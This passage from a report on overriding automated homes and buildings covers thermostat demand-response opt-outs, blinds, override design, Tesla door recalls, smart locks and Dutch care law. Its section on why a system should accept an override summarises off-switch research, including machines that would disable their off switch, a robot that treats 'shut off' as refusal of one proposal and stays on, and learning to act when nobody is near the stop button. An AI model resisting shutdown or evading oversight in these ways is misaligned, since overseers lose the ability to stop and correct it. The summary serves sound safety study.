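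Olivine also found a pattern in homes like the one in the Dutch offices. One brand of thermostat let people hold a temperature permanently, which blocked all automatic changes. The thermostats that kept rejecting signals almost always belonged to people who used them like ordinary ones, turning them up, down or off by hand. An opt-out rate doesn't count these people, because they never joined an event that they could then leave.

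### Why offices and homes differ

Effort explains part of the difference. In the Dutch offices, pressing one switch ended the problem permanently. In the Canadian homes, people had to act again at each event for only a few hours at their preferred temperature. Bailey and colleagues also found that households earning more than C$150,000 a year cut their use by about ten percentage points less than those earning under C$50,000, after allowing for their group and appliances. This would make sense if people weigh the reward against their time, but a dollar is also worth less to someone with a high income.

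Turning a thermostat dial is about as easy as pressing a blind switch, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. People also have to notice that something has changed. An office blind hums, moves within sight and blocks the view, while a water heater can switch off for three hours without anyone knowing. When the Canadian households did opt out, 90% of the devices they took back control of were thermostats, though part of this may be because homes with electric heaters can have a thermostat in several rooms. In Olivine's trial, none of the interviewed users of one brand had seen a notification about an event.

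Some automatic windows are much less noticeable than blinds, so they provide a useful test of this explanation. In a study by Clear and colleagues, the glass itself darkened gradually, and people were slightly more satisfied with full automation (4.1 out of 5) than with a version they could override (3.8). De la Barra and colleagues, who included the study in their review, suggest that people barely noticed the changes.

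Some discomfort is also immediate, such as glare on a screen, whereas a house takes time to warm up. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which used data from 27,764 thermostats, estimates that people who change the setting by 2 °F (about 1 °C) do so after roughly half an hour, and those who change it by 8 °F do so after 15 minutes. People act sooner when they are more uncomfortable, and a short event can end before many of them act at all. Some overrides are also part of a daily routine, according to the dissertation *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, so an opt-out rate may include people who turn the dial at bedtime every night and have no complaint about the utility.

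The reward probably matters less than utilities hope, since doubling it changed so little in Canada. But those households did receive a reward, while an office worker who leaves the blinds down gets a worse view and the employer gets the energy savings.

The remaining difference, and perhaps the largest, is who chose the system. Every Canadian household that faced peak events had agreed to take part, and more than half of those invited to the automatic scheme never joined it. The Dutch office workers got automatic blinds because they worked in that building. If a utility imposed its scheme on a whole street, the opt-out rate might be much closer to the rate for the blinds. Nobody has run that comparison with the same people and equipment, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from choice and how much from other differences, such as motor noise.

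### Satisfied, or not bothered?

An opt-out rate of 4% could mean that a utility's customers are happy, or that people put up with almost anything that takes effort to change. The Canadian results give some support to both explanations.

The strongest evidence that people were satisfied comes from the days when they opened the app. They had probably seen that an event was coming, and they could have stopped it with a tap or two. Savings in the automatic group rose slightly on those days, from 22% to 25%. They should have fallen if households were putting up with events only because they had not noticed them. These people seem to have looked at what the company was doing and let it continue.

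The evidence for inertia comes from the group with remote controls. Those households had joined a scheme for saving electricity, had the equipment and were also paid, yet most did almost nothing. If that doesn't show they opposed saving electricity, we can't treat the automatic group's inaction as support for it. The Indiana pilot also hints at inertia. Its thermostats had a comfort setting from 1 to 5, which determined how far the temperature could move, and they arrived set to 4. At the end of the summer, 48% were still on 4, but a quarter were on 1, the gentlest setting, so a sizeable minority did make a choice.

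Low override use is also hard to interpret for automatic façades. In one study in the review, people made 661 adjustments in a year when they controlled the façade manually, and nine when it was automatic with an override. The automatic system may have made most of the adjustments they wanted, or they may have given up on making their own.

Both readings can be partly true, because an override rate measures how often an event bothered people more than overriding it would have. If someone doesn't press a button on the wall beside her, the event bothered her very little, but if the button is four menus down in an app whose password she has forgotten, not pressing it means hardly anything. A low override rate is therefore good evidence of consent only if overriding is easy and people know they can do it. Even then, it is evidence only about the person who has the app. Her father in the spare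 room may be cold, but without the app he can't register an override.

A utility could learn more by requiring a random sample of households to choose, before an event, between taking part and keeping their usual temperature, with no default. If about 4% declined, the company could reasonably say its customers were content, but if 40% did, most of the apparent agreement would have been inertia. Bailey and colleagues surveyed participants at the end, but they instead asked how often reducing consumption had been worth people's time.

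Leaving automation off doesn't necessarily show continuing dissatisfaction either. The Dutch workers who permanently turned off the automatic control of their blinds were clearly dissatisfied at some point, but they may have left it off out of inertia. Someone who disabled it on a dark day in November would have had to remember to turn it back on in June.

### What overriding costs other people

An office worker who switches off automatic blinds does not pay for the extra cooling. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* used the behaviour recorded in the Dutch offices to simulate heating and cooling, and found that people who controlled the blinds by hand used almost three times as much energy as those who left them on automatic. (The paper gives its figures in watts per day, which is not a unit of energy, so the ratio is safer than the numbers themselves.)

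De la Barra and colleagues found a similar gap for lighting. In studies where people could not intervene, automatic venetian blinds saved up to 86% of the electricity used for lighting, and roller shades up to 75%. Where people could override them, the savings were 10% and 25%, respectively. These figures come from different buildings and use different comparisons, so overriding probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In the two studies that accounted for people's behaviour under both kinds of control, automation still saved energy. It doesn't always do so, however. In Trondheim, the room without an override used the most electricity.

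When households opt out of a utility's demand-reduction event, the lost savings affect everyone who shares the grid, but estimates of the loss differ. According to Bourg and colleagues, Sarran's study found that when 14.8% of Californian customers opted out, the total reduction in demand fell by the same percentage. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* (2022) modelled 403 thermostats in one of the Californian schemes and also found that about 15% of participants left each event, but estimated that this halved the savings.

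The higher estimate is possible because someone who opts out uses more electricity than normal. Her house has warmed up, so the air conditioner has to work hard to cool it again. In Olivine's trial, people who opted out also tended to set the temperature about a degree Fahrenheit lower than it had been before the event. The homes that stay in the event save less as it goes on, because their air conditioners start running again once the rooms warm to the higher setting.

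In the 2022 model, overrides in the last hour pushed demand higher than it would have been with no scheme. To see how this can happen, suppose 100 homes take part and 15 have left by the last hour. If the other 85 are each saving only 0.3 kW by then, they save 25.5 kW in total. The 15 that left would cancel that saving if each used 1.7 kW more than normal.

Grid planners care about how much supply they can count on when the system is under strain. The 2022 study measured this with effective load carrying capability, which expresses how much a resource contributes to reliability as a percentage of its capacity. Overrides lowered the scheme's figure from 34% to 25%, cutting its value to the grid by about a quarter. That is large enough to explain why a utility such as Xcel might want to lock thermostats in an emergency.

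But a utility has other ways to recover some of it. In the same study, overrides did the least damage in the first hour and the most in long events, so a utility could end each event sooner and move on to a different group of homes. It could also avoid calling on the same households two days in a row, which seems to have annoyed people in Indiana. The Canadian experiment also suggests that the default matters far more than the lock. Households that could stop the company at any time cut their use five times as much as those that had to act for themselves, and so few opted out that a lock could have added little.

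The case for allowing overrides is weaker on a very hot evening, when demand is highest, more people may want to leave, and the grid operator most needs them to stay. But people still in the scheme have the best reasons to override then, because their homes are hottest and a wrong decision by the utility could make someone ill.

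## How is an override built so that it works?

An override works only if everything it relies on works. A button in an app needs a charged phone, a password, an internet connection and a company's server. A radiator valve needs only someone strong enough to turn it. Chandra and Navneet point out that ethical guidelines for AI give broad principles, but designers lack practical patterns for applying them in homes. The rules for industrial machinery are better developed, and designers can also learn from some of the car industry's recent mistakes.

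### Five kinds of override

The weakest kind of override corrects a single action. A tenant can press a button to raise blinds that the automation has lowered, but it may lower them again ten minutes later. She still depends on the automation to accept her command and not repeat its own.

A timed hold, like the 30-minute pause in the Italian office, keeps her choice in place for a while. She has to press the button less often, but a designer has usually set the hold's length, and it may run out in the middle of a meeting.

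She can also switch the automation off, as most of the Dutch office workers did. No rule will then move the blinds until somebody turns the automation back on. But she still relies on software to carry out her own commands and to keep the automation off after a power cut or update.

With local control, commands go from a wall switch or a hub in the home to the device without passing through the internet. They still work if the connection fails or a company suspends the user's account, which is why Brandon Jackson could run much of his house without Alexa. Local control still needs electricity, working electronics and a manufacturer that doesn't require a login.

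The strongest kind of override is a physical bypass, such as a crank for a blind, a key for an electronic lock or a handwheel on a valve. It works without power or software, provided the mechanism is in good repair and the person using it knows where it is and can move it. It can also bypass a useful control. If a tenant opens a heating valve by hand, the thermostat may no longer be able to close it when the room gets too hot.

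The overrides are ordered by how much else has to work for each to work, not by how good they are. For everyday use, pressing one button is best, and someone whose only override is the fuse box may have to turn off the fridge to stop the blinds. A home therefore needs more than one kind. The stronger ones also need occasional testing, for example by unplugging the router for an evening to see which lights still work.

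### Finding the control and reaching it

Before a person can override a system, she has to know that one has acted and which one it was. A warm bedroom in August could result from a utility's adjustment, a schedule, a faulty sensor or a broken air conditioner. Lisa Bledsoe, the Xcel customer, paid $99 for a repair visit because she wrongly thought her air conditioner was broken.

In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards argued that a system which acts on inferences about people must be able to show them what it knows, how it knows it and what it will do next. They thought people also had to be able to step in, because designers could never program in every reason someone might want something different. For example, an outdoor blind that is about to retract could display the wind speed and a 30-second countdown. The tenant would have time to stop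 it, but would also see if high wind was a reason to let it retract.

At Delft University of Technology, de la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues asked 20 people to try six sets of controls in a small test office (*Interface design for lighting and shading controls*, 2026). With each set, the participants turned the lights to 50% and the roller shade to halfway, then sat down to work at a computer. The automation then changed both settings, and the participants had to restore them.

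Three of the set-ups used ordinary switches, placed by the door, on the desk, or split between the door and the window. The other three used a tablet on the desk. One showed only the controls, another also showed the current state of the lights and shade, and the last added a message when the task was complete.

Moving the switches from the wall to the desk raised the average rating for ease of access from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 5, even though the room measured only 2.45 by 2.95 metres. The desk switches and the basic tablet both scored 3.7 for completing the tasks quickly, but showing the current state raised the tablet's score to 4.9. The completion message made no meaningful difference.

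In a statistical model of overall satisfaction, reach had the largest coefficient (2.32), followed by ease of use (1.83) and information (0.60). The coefficient for information may understate its value, because showing the current state also made the tablet seem easier to use.

The participants were 23 to 40 years old, worked in technical fields and were told to take back control. In a real office, people might not notice that the automation had acted, or might not bother to correct it. The results also provide little evidence about older people who find touchscreens difficult. When the researchers asked about a shared office, more participants favoured controls on the wall, so the best position for one person may not be the best for a group.

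### Speed, duration and what happens next

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action, usually pressing a red button on a yellow background, be enough to trigger the stop. The function must work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. The button stays in until somebody releases it by hand, and releasing it must allow a restart but not cause one.

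A heavy blade may need power to brake quickly, so the standard also allows a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. Similarly, a motorised garage door that is closing on a bicycle should reverse instead of just losing power. A heating system can respond much more slowly, as long as its screen immediately shows that it has accepted the command. Otherwise people may press the button again and cancel their own override.

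How long an override should last depends on whether it would be worse for it to end too early or too late. An emergency stop must not expire, because somebody may have an arm in the machine. A manual heating setting probably should expire, since a tenant who turns the heating up before going on holiday would otherwise heat an empty flat for two weeks.

If the Dutch blinds had returned to automatic mode every morning, the building would have used less energy, but people who had rejected the system would have had to reject it again every day. A designer could let occupants choose whether an override lasts "until tonight" or "until I change it".

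A system also needs a fallback state, which is a simpler mode, tested in advance, that it returns to when someone overrides it or it fails. For smart heating, this might be an ordinary thermostat set to 19 °C, with protection against frozen pipes. For an electric lock, the designer has to decide whether it opens in a power cut ("fail-safe") or stays locked ("fail-secure"). A fail-secure lock on an escape route needs an inside handle that works mechanically. Stopping is not always a good fallback, because a blind that stops partway down during a storm may tear.

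An operator may also be able to disable the override. The control interface in the Olivine thermostat trial, for example, had a setting that let operators block overrides. Occupants may not be able to see such a setting, so they may not know whether the dial will work. If an operator keeps this power, the device should show in advance that an override is unavailable, so that occupants don't first find out when they turn the dial during a heatwave.

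### Car doors that need electricity

Electronic car doors have shown that a mechanical backup can exist and still fail people. The button or handle signals an electric latch, so people need another way to open the door if the battery runs down or a crash cuts the power.

In September 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021. Its *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025) describes nine complaints. Most commonly, a parent got out to fetch a child from the back seat, or had just put the child in, and then could not reopen a door. Four people said they broke a window. Nobody reported seeing a low-battery warning beforehand.

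The cars had manual releases inside, but a small child might not be able to reach or work them, and there was no manual way to open the doors from outside. The owner's manual explained how to restore power by connecting a separate 12-volt source to two points on the outside of the car, but few parents in a car park would have the equipment to do this. By late October, NHTSA had 16 reports. In its *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to describe its plan for removing trapped occupants when the voltage was low.

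In another complaint, the owner of a 2022 Model 3 said that the electronic doors stopped working after a head-on collision and that he could not find the manual release. He escaped through a rear window after the car caught fire. The front doors have an unlabelled release lever in front of the window switches, and the back doors have no manual release.

In July 2026, NHTSA denied his petition for a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) explains that the agency had found only his complaint among about 179,000 cars. The federal standard for door locks and latches is meant to keep people from being thrown out in a crash, and it doesn't regulate where an emergency release is placed or how it is labeled.

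Having only one complaint is weak evidence that the design is safe, because most drivers never need the lever and some who do may not survive to complain. *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that identified at least 15 deaths in crashes where Tesla doors could not open. That count does not show how many of those people a better release would have saved, since some may have been too badly injured to get out.

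NHTSA did accept that a hidden release creates a risk. It granted a separate petition to start work on a rule requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. The petition proposed that the rule apply from 2030, but Kovac quotes a safety lawyer who thinks that date is unlikely and says other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A bill that would require the agency to issue such a rule had cleared a House committee in May but had not passed either chamber.

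China has moved faster. Carscoops' *Tesla's Hidden Door Handle Drama Could Change Every New Car In America* (2026) reports that the Chinese standard GB 48001-2026 will require mechanical releases on new vehicles from 2027. In August 2026, Tesla announced a recall in China. *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes it as the largest in the country's history. Wiredesk's *US safety regulators probe Tesla Model Y door handle entrapment reports* (2026) reports that it covers 2,975,910 cars and that XPeng, a Chinese manufacturer, is recalling about 264,000 more. NHTSA was still examining the Model Y at that point.

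The Model 3's lever works without power, but it does not help people in a burning car who cannot find it. One remedy would be a single handle that operates the electric latch when pulled lightly and a mechanical cable when pulled harder, so that people practise the right movement every day. In the back seats, an obvious inside handle could let a toddler open the door on a motorway, and it would not help a baby in a hot car, so an adult also needs a release that works from outside.

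### Why a system should accept an override

A machine designed to achieve a goal may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so disabling the switch would help it complete the task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes designing the machine to serve a person's preferences while leaving it uncertain about what they are.

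In their game, the machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Suppose a system is considering whether to lower a tenant's blinds. There is a 0.6 probability that the sun is in her eyes, in which case lowering them is worth +2 to her. There is a 0.4 probability that she is enjoying the view, in which case it is worth −4. The expected values are:

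- Acting immediately: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4
- Doing nothing: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action only when it helps her. Letting her decide is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

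If the tenant gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, she sometimes refuses a useful lowering and sometimes allows a harmful one. The value of letting her decide is then 1.2(1 − *e*) − 1.6*e*, or 1.2 − 2.8*e*. This is better than doing nothing as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so it makes sense to consult the tenant even if she is fairly careless.

The case for asking is weaker when the system is more certain. If the probability of glare is 0.95, acting immediately is worth 1.7, and a perfect answer would raise this only to 1.9. Asking is worse than acting if she answers wrongly more than about 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against both overconfident machines, which are hard to correct, and underconfident ones, which are ineffective.

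Bellotti and Edwards had recommended something similar without the mathematics. If a system has only slight doubt about what people want, it should act and give them an effective way to correct it. If it has significant doubt, it should ask them to confirm first, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer them the available choices.

These results assume that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has a program for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the program suits. The payoff for a match is 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running an old program on the new system has a payoff of -1 because it fails harmlessly, but running a new program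 on the old system has a payoff of -5 because it crashes the computer.

If the four combinations are equally likely, an assistant that always asks averages at most 1. If it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision, which is another argument for showing people what a system knows. But Garber and colleagues found that a partial remedy can backfire. In some cases, the assistant's best policy was to defer less when the human had more information.

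The games also assume that the person and the machine have the same interests. A thermostat that also serves a utility may do better for the utility by refusing a household's command, so the argument gives it no reason to obey. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond question whether even well-designed machines still defer to people when several machines interact. If each machine expects another to act first, waiting for a person can leave it worse off.

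Relying on the machine's calculations alone is also risky, because if it misjudges what the tenant wants, its decision about whether to obey her may be wrong too. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The reply argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A hard-wired emergency stop is a simple example, since it cuts the power whatever the software has calculated.

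### Too many questions

Asking also takes up the tenant's time and attention. If these are worth *c* per request, letting her decide is worth 1.2 − 2.8*e* − *c*. With an error rate of 10%, this is better than doing nothing as long as *c* is below 0.92. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be so annoying as to be practically useless.

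Notification fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. The tenant may consider the first request of the day carefully, but by the thirtieth she taps "yes" to clear the screen. Her answers no longer depend on whether she wants the blinds down, so asking her is worth the same as acting immediately, −0.4, less the burden of the interruption. Adding requests can therefore reduce people's control, even when the designer meant to increase it.

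A good override reduces the need to ask. Suppose the system lowers the blinds without asking, but the tenant can raise them at once from her desk, so a wrong guess does only 0.3 worth of harm. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.08. This is nearly as good as asking and getting a perfect answer, and better than asking if the effort of answering subtracts 0.2. The same approach would be a mistake for unlocking the front door, because a few seconds may be enough for a stranger to walk in.

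An override should also let people refuse one action without shutting the whole system off. Freedman and Gleave consider a robot that has a hundred chances to act, while the person can only approve each proposal or tell the robot to shut off. The robot's best policy may be to treat "shut off" as a refusal of that one proposal, stay on and try another. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem by giving the person a separate way to refuse a single proposal. For the same reason, the button that raises the blinds should be separate from the one that turns off the automation.

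In the off-switch game, an override is evidence of what a person wants, which suggests that systems should learn from it. But the tenant may have raised the blinds only because a friend was waving from the street, so a system could wait for several similar corrections and then ask whether she wants a new rule.

Learning from emergency stops is more dangerous, because a machine rewarded for avoiding them might learn to act when nobody is near the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a possible solution from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016). If there are some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning methods can arrive at the same policy they would have reached without interruptions.

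### When to limit an override

Designers should limit an override when using it could seriously hurt someone and the person at the control is unlikely to know better than the system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler could not judge whether something was wrong. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, so a limit based on poor judgement should not exclude people who only need a different kind of button.

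Other limits protect people who are not at the control. In many buildings, magnets hold fire doors open during the day and release them when the alarm goes off, so they close and keep smoke out of the stairs. An occupant should not be able to override this and keep the doors open, because people on other floors depend on them, but she can still push one open and walk through.

A safety interlock prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state, and can also let people stop it. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, so anyone can stop it by opening the door.

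Fire doors and microwaves suggest that designers should usually limit people's ability to keep a hazard going, but preserve their ability to stop a machine or get out. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous, though. For example, turning off a fan that clears smoke from a stairwell could kill someone. ISO 13850 addresses a related danger by requiring that an emergency stop not interfere with equipment for releasing trapped people.

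A locked thermostat protects other people by reducing demand on the grid, but the lock applies even to a household with a sick resident. Some hospital record systems handle rare but serious exceptions with a "break-glass" function, which lets a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency after giving a reason that somebody reviews later. A utility could similarly let a household unlock its thermostat immediately by stating a medical need, and investigate suspicious cases afterwards. Some people would lie, so the grid operator would have to plan for a smaller reduction in demand.

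## Who may override whom in a shared home, a rented flat or a care home?

One person's override can constrain another. An office worker who raises the blinds to see the view may put the sun in a colleague's eyes, and the simulated assistant that freed its user trapped a bystander in a hallway. Colleagues can usually talk it over as equals, but couples, landlords and tenants, and care workers and residents often can't, because one person bought the system, owns the building or has a duty to keep the other safe.

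### The person who installed it

In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people who lived in shared smart homes, half of whom had led their household's adoption of the devices. Long after setup, these installers kept an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing the devices. If the kitchen lights stop responding while the installer is at work, the rest of the household may have to phone for help or manage without light.

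The participants voiced few privacy concerns about one another. Geeng and Roesner thought this might be due to their sample. That seems likely, because people who are afraid of the person running their home are unlikely to volunteer for a study about it.

Households also need finer rules than who may use which device. For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (2018), Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people about who should be able to use particular functions of smart devices. The answers depended on the relationship and the circumstances, and often differed between two functions of the same device. For example, a parent might let a babysitter play music through a speaker but not order goods through it.

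Getting people to use such permissions is harder. Eric Zeng and Roesner built an app with several kinds of access control and tested it in seven households for a month in 2019. People made little use of the controls, partly because they trusted each other. Leaving the controls unused does no harm in a household where people get on, and talking about the heating is probably better than programming rules for it. But it also leaves the person who installed the system in charge by default, and the others may not notice until the relationship goes wrong.

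The companies that run the devices also have some control. Seymour (2020), in *Re-Thinking Smartness*, argues that this separates today's smart homes from those early researchers imagined, where residents would own and control their own data. He gave households a tool that showed where their devices sent data and let them restrict it. Over six weeks their preferences shifted, and some people worked together to solve privacy problems. Seymour also points out that European data protection law deals only with the rights of individuals. That is awkward when a camera records three people in one kitchen, because one may want the recording deleted and another may need it as evidence.

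### When a partner controls the house

For *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), the *New York Times* reporter Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman had turned on her air conditioner, and it then switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front door changed every day and she could not work out why. A third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

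None of this takes much skill. Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 survivors and professionals for *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), a study of how abusers use technology in general. Many of the abusers used ordinary apps and accounts that they had access to. Protection against hackers does little in such cases, because the system receives a valid command from an authorised user. Neither set of interviews can show how common abuse through smart homes is.

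The victim can usually override the system too. If her former partner turns the heating off from his phone, she can turn it back on at the wall. But he can turn it off again, even in the middle of the night, without feeling the cold himself. She may also spend weeks thinking that the boiler is faulty or that she is losing her mind.

Separate accounts are one possible remedy. If each adult has their own, nobody needs to share a password, and one person can leave without disrupting everything for the other. But a system usually has an administrator who can add and remove other users. An abusive partner who set up the system keeps that role, and an abuser who can demand to see their partner's phone can also demand the partner's password.

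A log that both of them can see would show her that a command from his phone turned off the heating. She would know she was not imagining things, and she could show the record to the police. But the same log might also show him when she unlocked the front door and how long she was out. Letting users hide their own entries would allow her to keep this private, but it would also allow him to hide his commands.

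After a separation, a woman needs a way to cut off her former partner's access to the home's devices completely. She can often do this by resetting every device, if she can find them all, but a reset may erase the evidence of what he did. If she asks the manufacturer to remove him, its staff have to decide who really lives in the house. If they act on her word alone, he can make the same request and lock her out, but if they insist on a court order, she may wait for weeks.

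Under SB 1394, a 2024 California law, a driver can have a car's manufacturer end another person's remote access to the car. She must send proof that she owns the car or a court order giving her the use of it, and the company then has two business days to act. A similar rule would be harder to apply to homes, because both people may be on the lease. In either case, the person who loses access will notice, and that may put the other person in danger.

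Designers could also give priority to whoever is in the building. After someone changes the thermostat by hand, for example, it could block remote commands until the next day. A former partner who wanted to make the house cold would then have to go there, and the woman living there would probably see him. This rule would not help a woman who still lives with her abuser. It would also need an exception for emergency shut-offs, so that a daughter at work could turn off a cooker her father has left on.

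### A two-dollar key

Landlords have a simpler kind of power over who gets in. In September 2018, the owners of a building on West 45th Street in Manhattan installed Latch smart locks in the lobby, mailroom and lift. They said they were responding to a burglary the month before, according to Gothamist's *Hell's Kitchen Landlord Sued For Keyless Entry System Agrees To Provide Keys* (2019). Tenants could use a phone app or a keycard, but five sued for ordinary keys.

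The tenants feared that either method would let someone track them. Engadget's *Tenants win right to have physical keys in NY smart lock case* (2019) reports that Latch's privacy policy allowed the app to collect location data and use it for marketing. Latch told Gothamist that it did neither. The owners said tenants could turn off the app's GPS tracking, but this does not address the worry about a record of every entry. Latch later said that only the resident could see the access history for a private home.

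Some tenants also found the app too complicated. According to Digital Trends, 93-year-old Tony Mysak had so much trouble with it that he was effectively trapped at home. A keycard should have let him avoid the app, so either he did not have one that worked for him or the report exaggerates. CBS News' *Hell's Kitchen Residents File Lawsuit Against Landlords Over Keyless Entry* reports that the older tenants also suspected the owners of using the system to push them out. Their suspicion was understandable, since the five were protected tenants who had stayed through the building's renovation, but nobody proved it.

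In May 2019, a judge signed a settlement that required the owners to provide physical keys but set no legal precedent. One tenant, Ron Sharpe, guessed that his new key "probably cost $2 at a hardware store", and another said the lawsuit had cost them thousands.

A metal key leaves no record of who came in and when, but it is not the best option for everybody. If a woman's former partner has copied her key, she needs a locksmith, whereas she could cancel a code in a minute. Someone with three different carers a week can give each a code that works only in the mornings. The settlement added keys for the people who wanted them and left the smart lock in place for their neighbours. Each metal key slightly increases the security risk for those neighbours, because somebody could lose or copy it.

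In Brownsville, Brooklyn, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-regulated complex of about 700 flats, objected to their landlord's plan for facial recognition at the entrances before the equipment arrived. According to Gothamist, landlords of rent-regulated buildings that date from before 1974 need the state's permission to modify a service. More than 130 tenants filed objections in the spring of 2019. They did not want their landlord to watch them more closely, and they worried that software known to make more mistakes with darker-skinned faces would lock them out of their homes. The landlord dropped the plan that November.

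The tenants on West 45th Street had to live with their lock for about eight months and pay lawyers. In Brownsville, the landlord had to ask permission first, so the delay burdened him more than the tenants. But that protection came from rent regulation, so a tenant in an unregulated flat would not have had it.

Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal responded to the Manhattan case with a state bill to stop landlords from making a smart lock the only way in. New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 mostly regulates how landlords handle tenants' data. Landlords with smart entry systems need a tenant's express consent before collecting the information that identifies her to the system, such as a fingerprint or a card number. They may collect only what the system needs, must generally delete entry records within 90 days, and may not sell the data or use it to harass tenants. Existing buildings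 had until January 2023 to comply.

The act would have dealt with much of what worried the five tenants. It does less for someone like Mysak, because limits on data don't make an app easier to use, and the act does not clearly entitle a tenant who refuses consent to a metal key. If the smart lock is the only way into her flat, she is in the position that Langheinrich compared to blackmail. The act gives tenants a right to sue over the unlawful sale of their data, but not over most other breaches. It regulates facial recognition but doesn't ban it. In 2023, city council members proposed banning landlords from using biometric recognition to identify tenants. That bill lapsed at the end of the year, and supporters reintroduced it in 2024.

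### Sensors instead of locked wards

In a care home, the people who run the system are usually trying to protect the people they constrain. Many homes lock their dementia wards because a resident might walk into traffic or get lost in the cold. A door sensor or a tracking tag may let her use the garden, since staff will know where she is. Dutch health inspectors encouraged care technology partly because they hoped it would reduce the use of bed rails, restraint belts and locked doors.

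In *Toezichthoudende domotica*, a guide for Dutch care institutions, Niemeijer, Depla and colleagues ask whether the technology gives residents more freedom of movement or is another way of limiting it. In a later study, published in 2015, Niemeijer and others observed residents in a nursing home for people with dementia and a care facility for people with intellectual disabilities. Some residents explored the new spaces open to them, and some got lost there. Others resisted the technology because they felt stigmatised, disliked being watched or missed having company, which nurses provide when they check on residents in person.

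The same device can have opposite effects depending on what the staff do. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a man opens the garden door at night. If a nurse comes and walks with him, the alarm has helped him use the garden. If she leads him back to bed every time, it confines him as effectively as a lock, even though an inspector would find the door unlocked. The Dutch government accepted in 2017–18 that cameras and listening devices could count as restricting freedom, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

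### When a resident resists being watched

In the Netherlands, the Care and Coercion Act has applied since 2020 to people with dementia or an intellectual disability. *Wet zorg en dwang psychogeriatrische en verstandelijk gehandicapte cliënten* (2022), the text of the Act on the official site Dwang in de zorg, defines care as involuntary if it falls into one of nine categories and the client or her representative resists it. One category is supervision, which, according to a guide on the same site, includes cameras and other electronic devices in a client's private room, as well as technology that tracks where she is.

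A person can resist even if she is unable to weigh up the decision. If her son, as her representative, has agreed to a tracking bracelet and she keeps pulling it off, his agreement is not enough. Any earlier consent lapses as soon as she resists, so her own acceptance of the bracelet in March is not enough if she starts pulling it off in June.

Her carers may then continue only if it is necessary to prevent serious harm, and they must follow a set procedure. The professional responsible for her care meets a colleague from another discipline, and the woman and her son can attend. They must discuss how likely the harm is, why she behaves as she does, what part her surroundings play and whether a voluntary arrangement would work. If she walks out every afternoon because she is bored, for example, an afternoon walk may make the bracelet unnecessary. If no voluntary arrangement would work, they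 must choose a measure that is effective, proportionate to the risk and no more intrusive than necessary.

The measure can go into her care plan for up to three months, and another specialist, whose independence the law protects, reviews the plan. To extend the measure for three more months, the team must bring in an expert who is not involved in her care. To continue after that, they must ask for advice from someone outside the organisation. If they don't follow the advice, they must record why. Later extensions can last up to six months each.

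Under the act, if a resident cannot make the decision herself, a measure that locks her in or restricts her movement for some time has to go through the procedure even when neither she nor her son objects. Supervision, such as a camera in her bedroom, doesn't have to go through it as long as nobody resists and it doesn't also restrict her movement. This is reasonable for a bed sensor that nobody minds, but less reassuring for a camera she has never noticed, because she cannot resist something she doesn't know is there.

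The act also covers only care by a care provider, so it does not apply to a son who puts a camera on his mother's bookshelf. The CEG (2020), the Dutch Centre for Ethics and Health, points out that relatives do install sensors, sometimes without the knowledge of the person they are watching. It calls for good moral and legal arrangements for this and favours leaving the resident as much control as possible.

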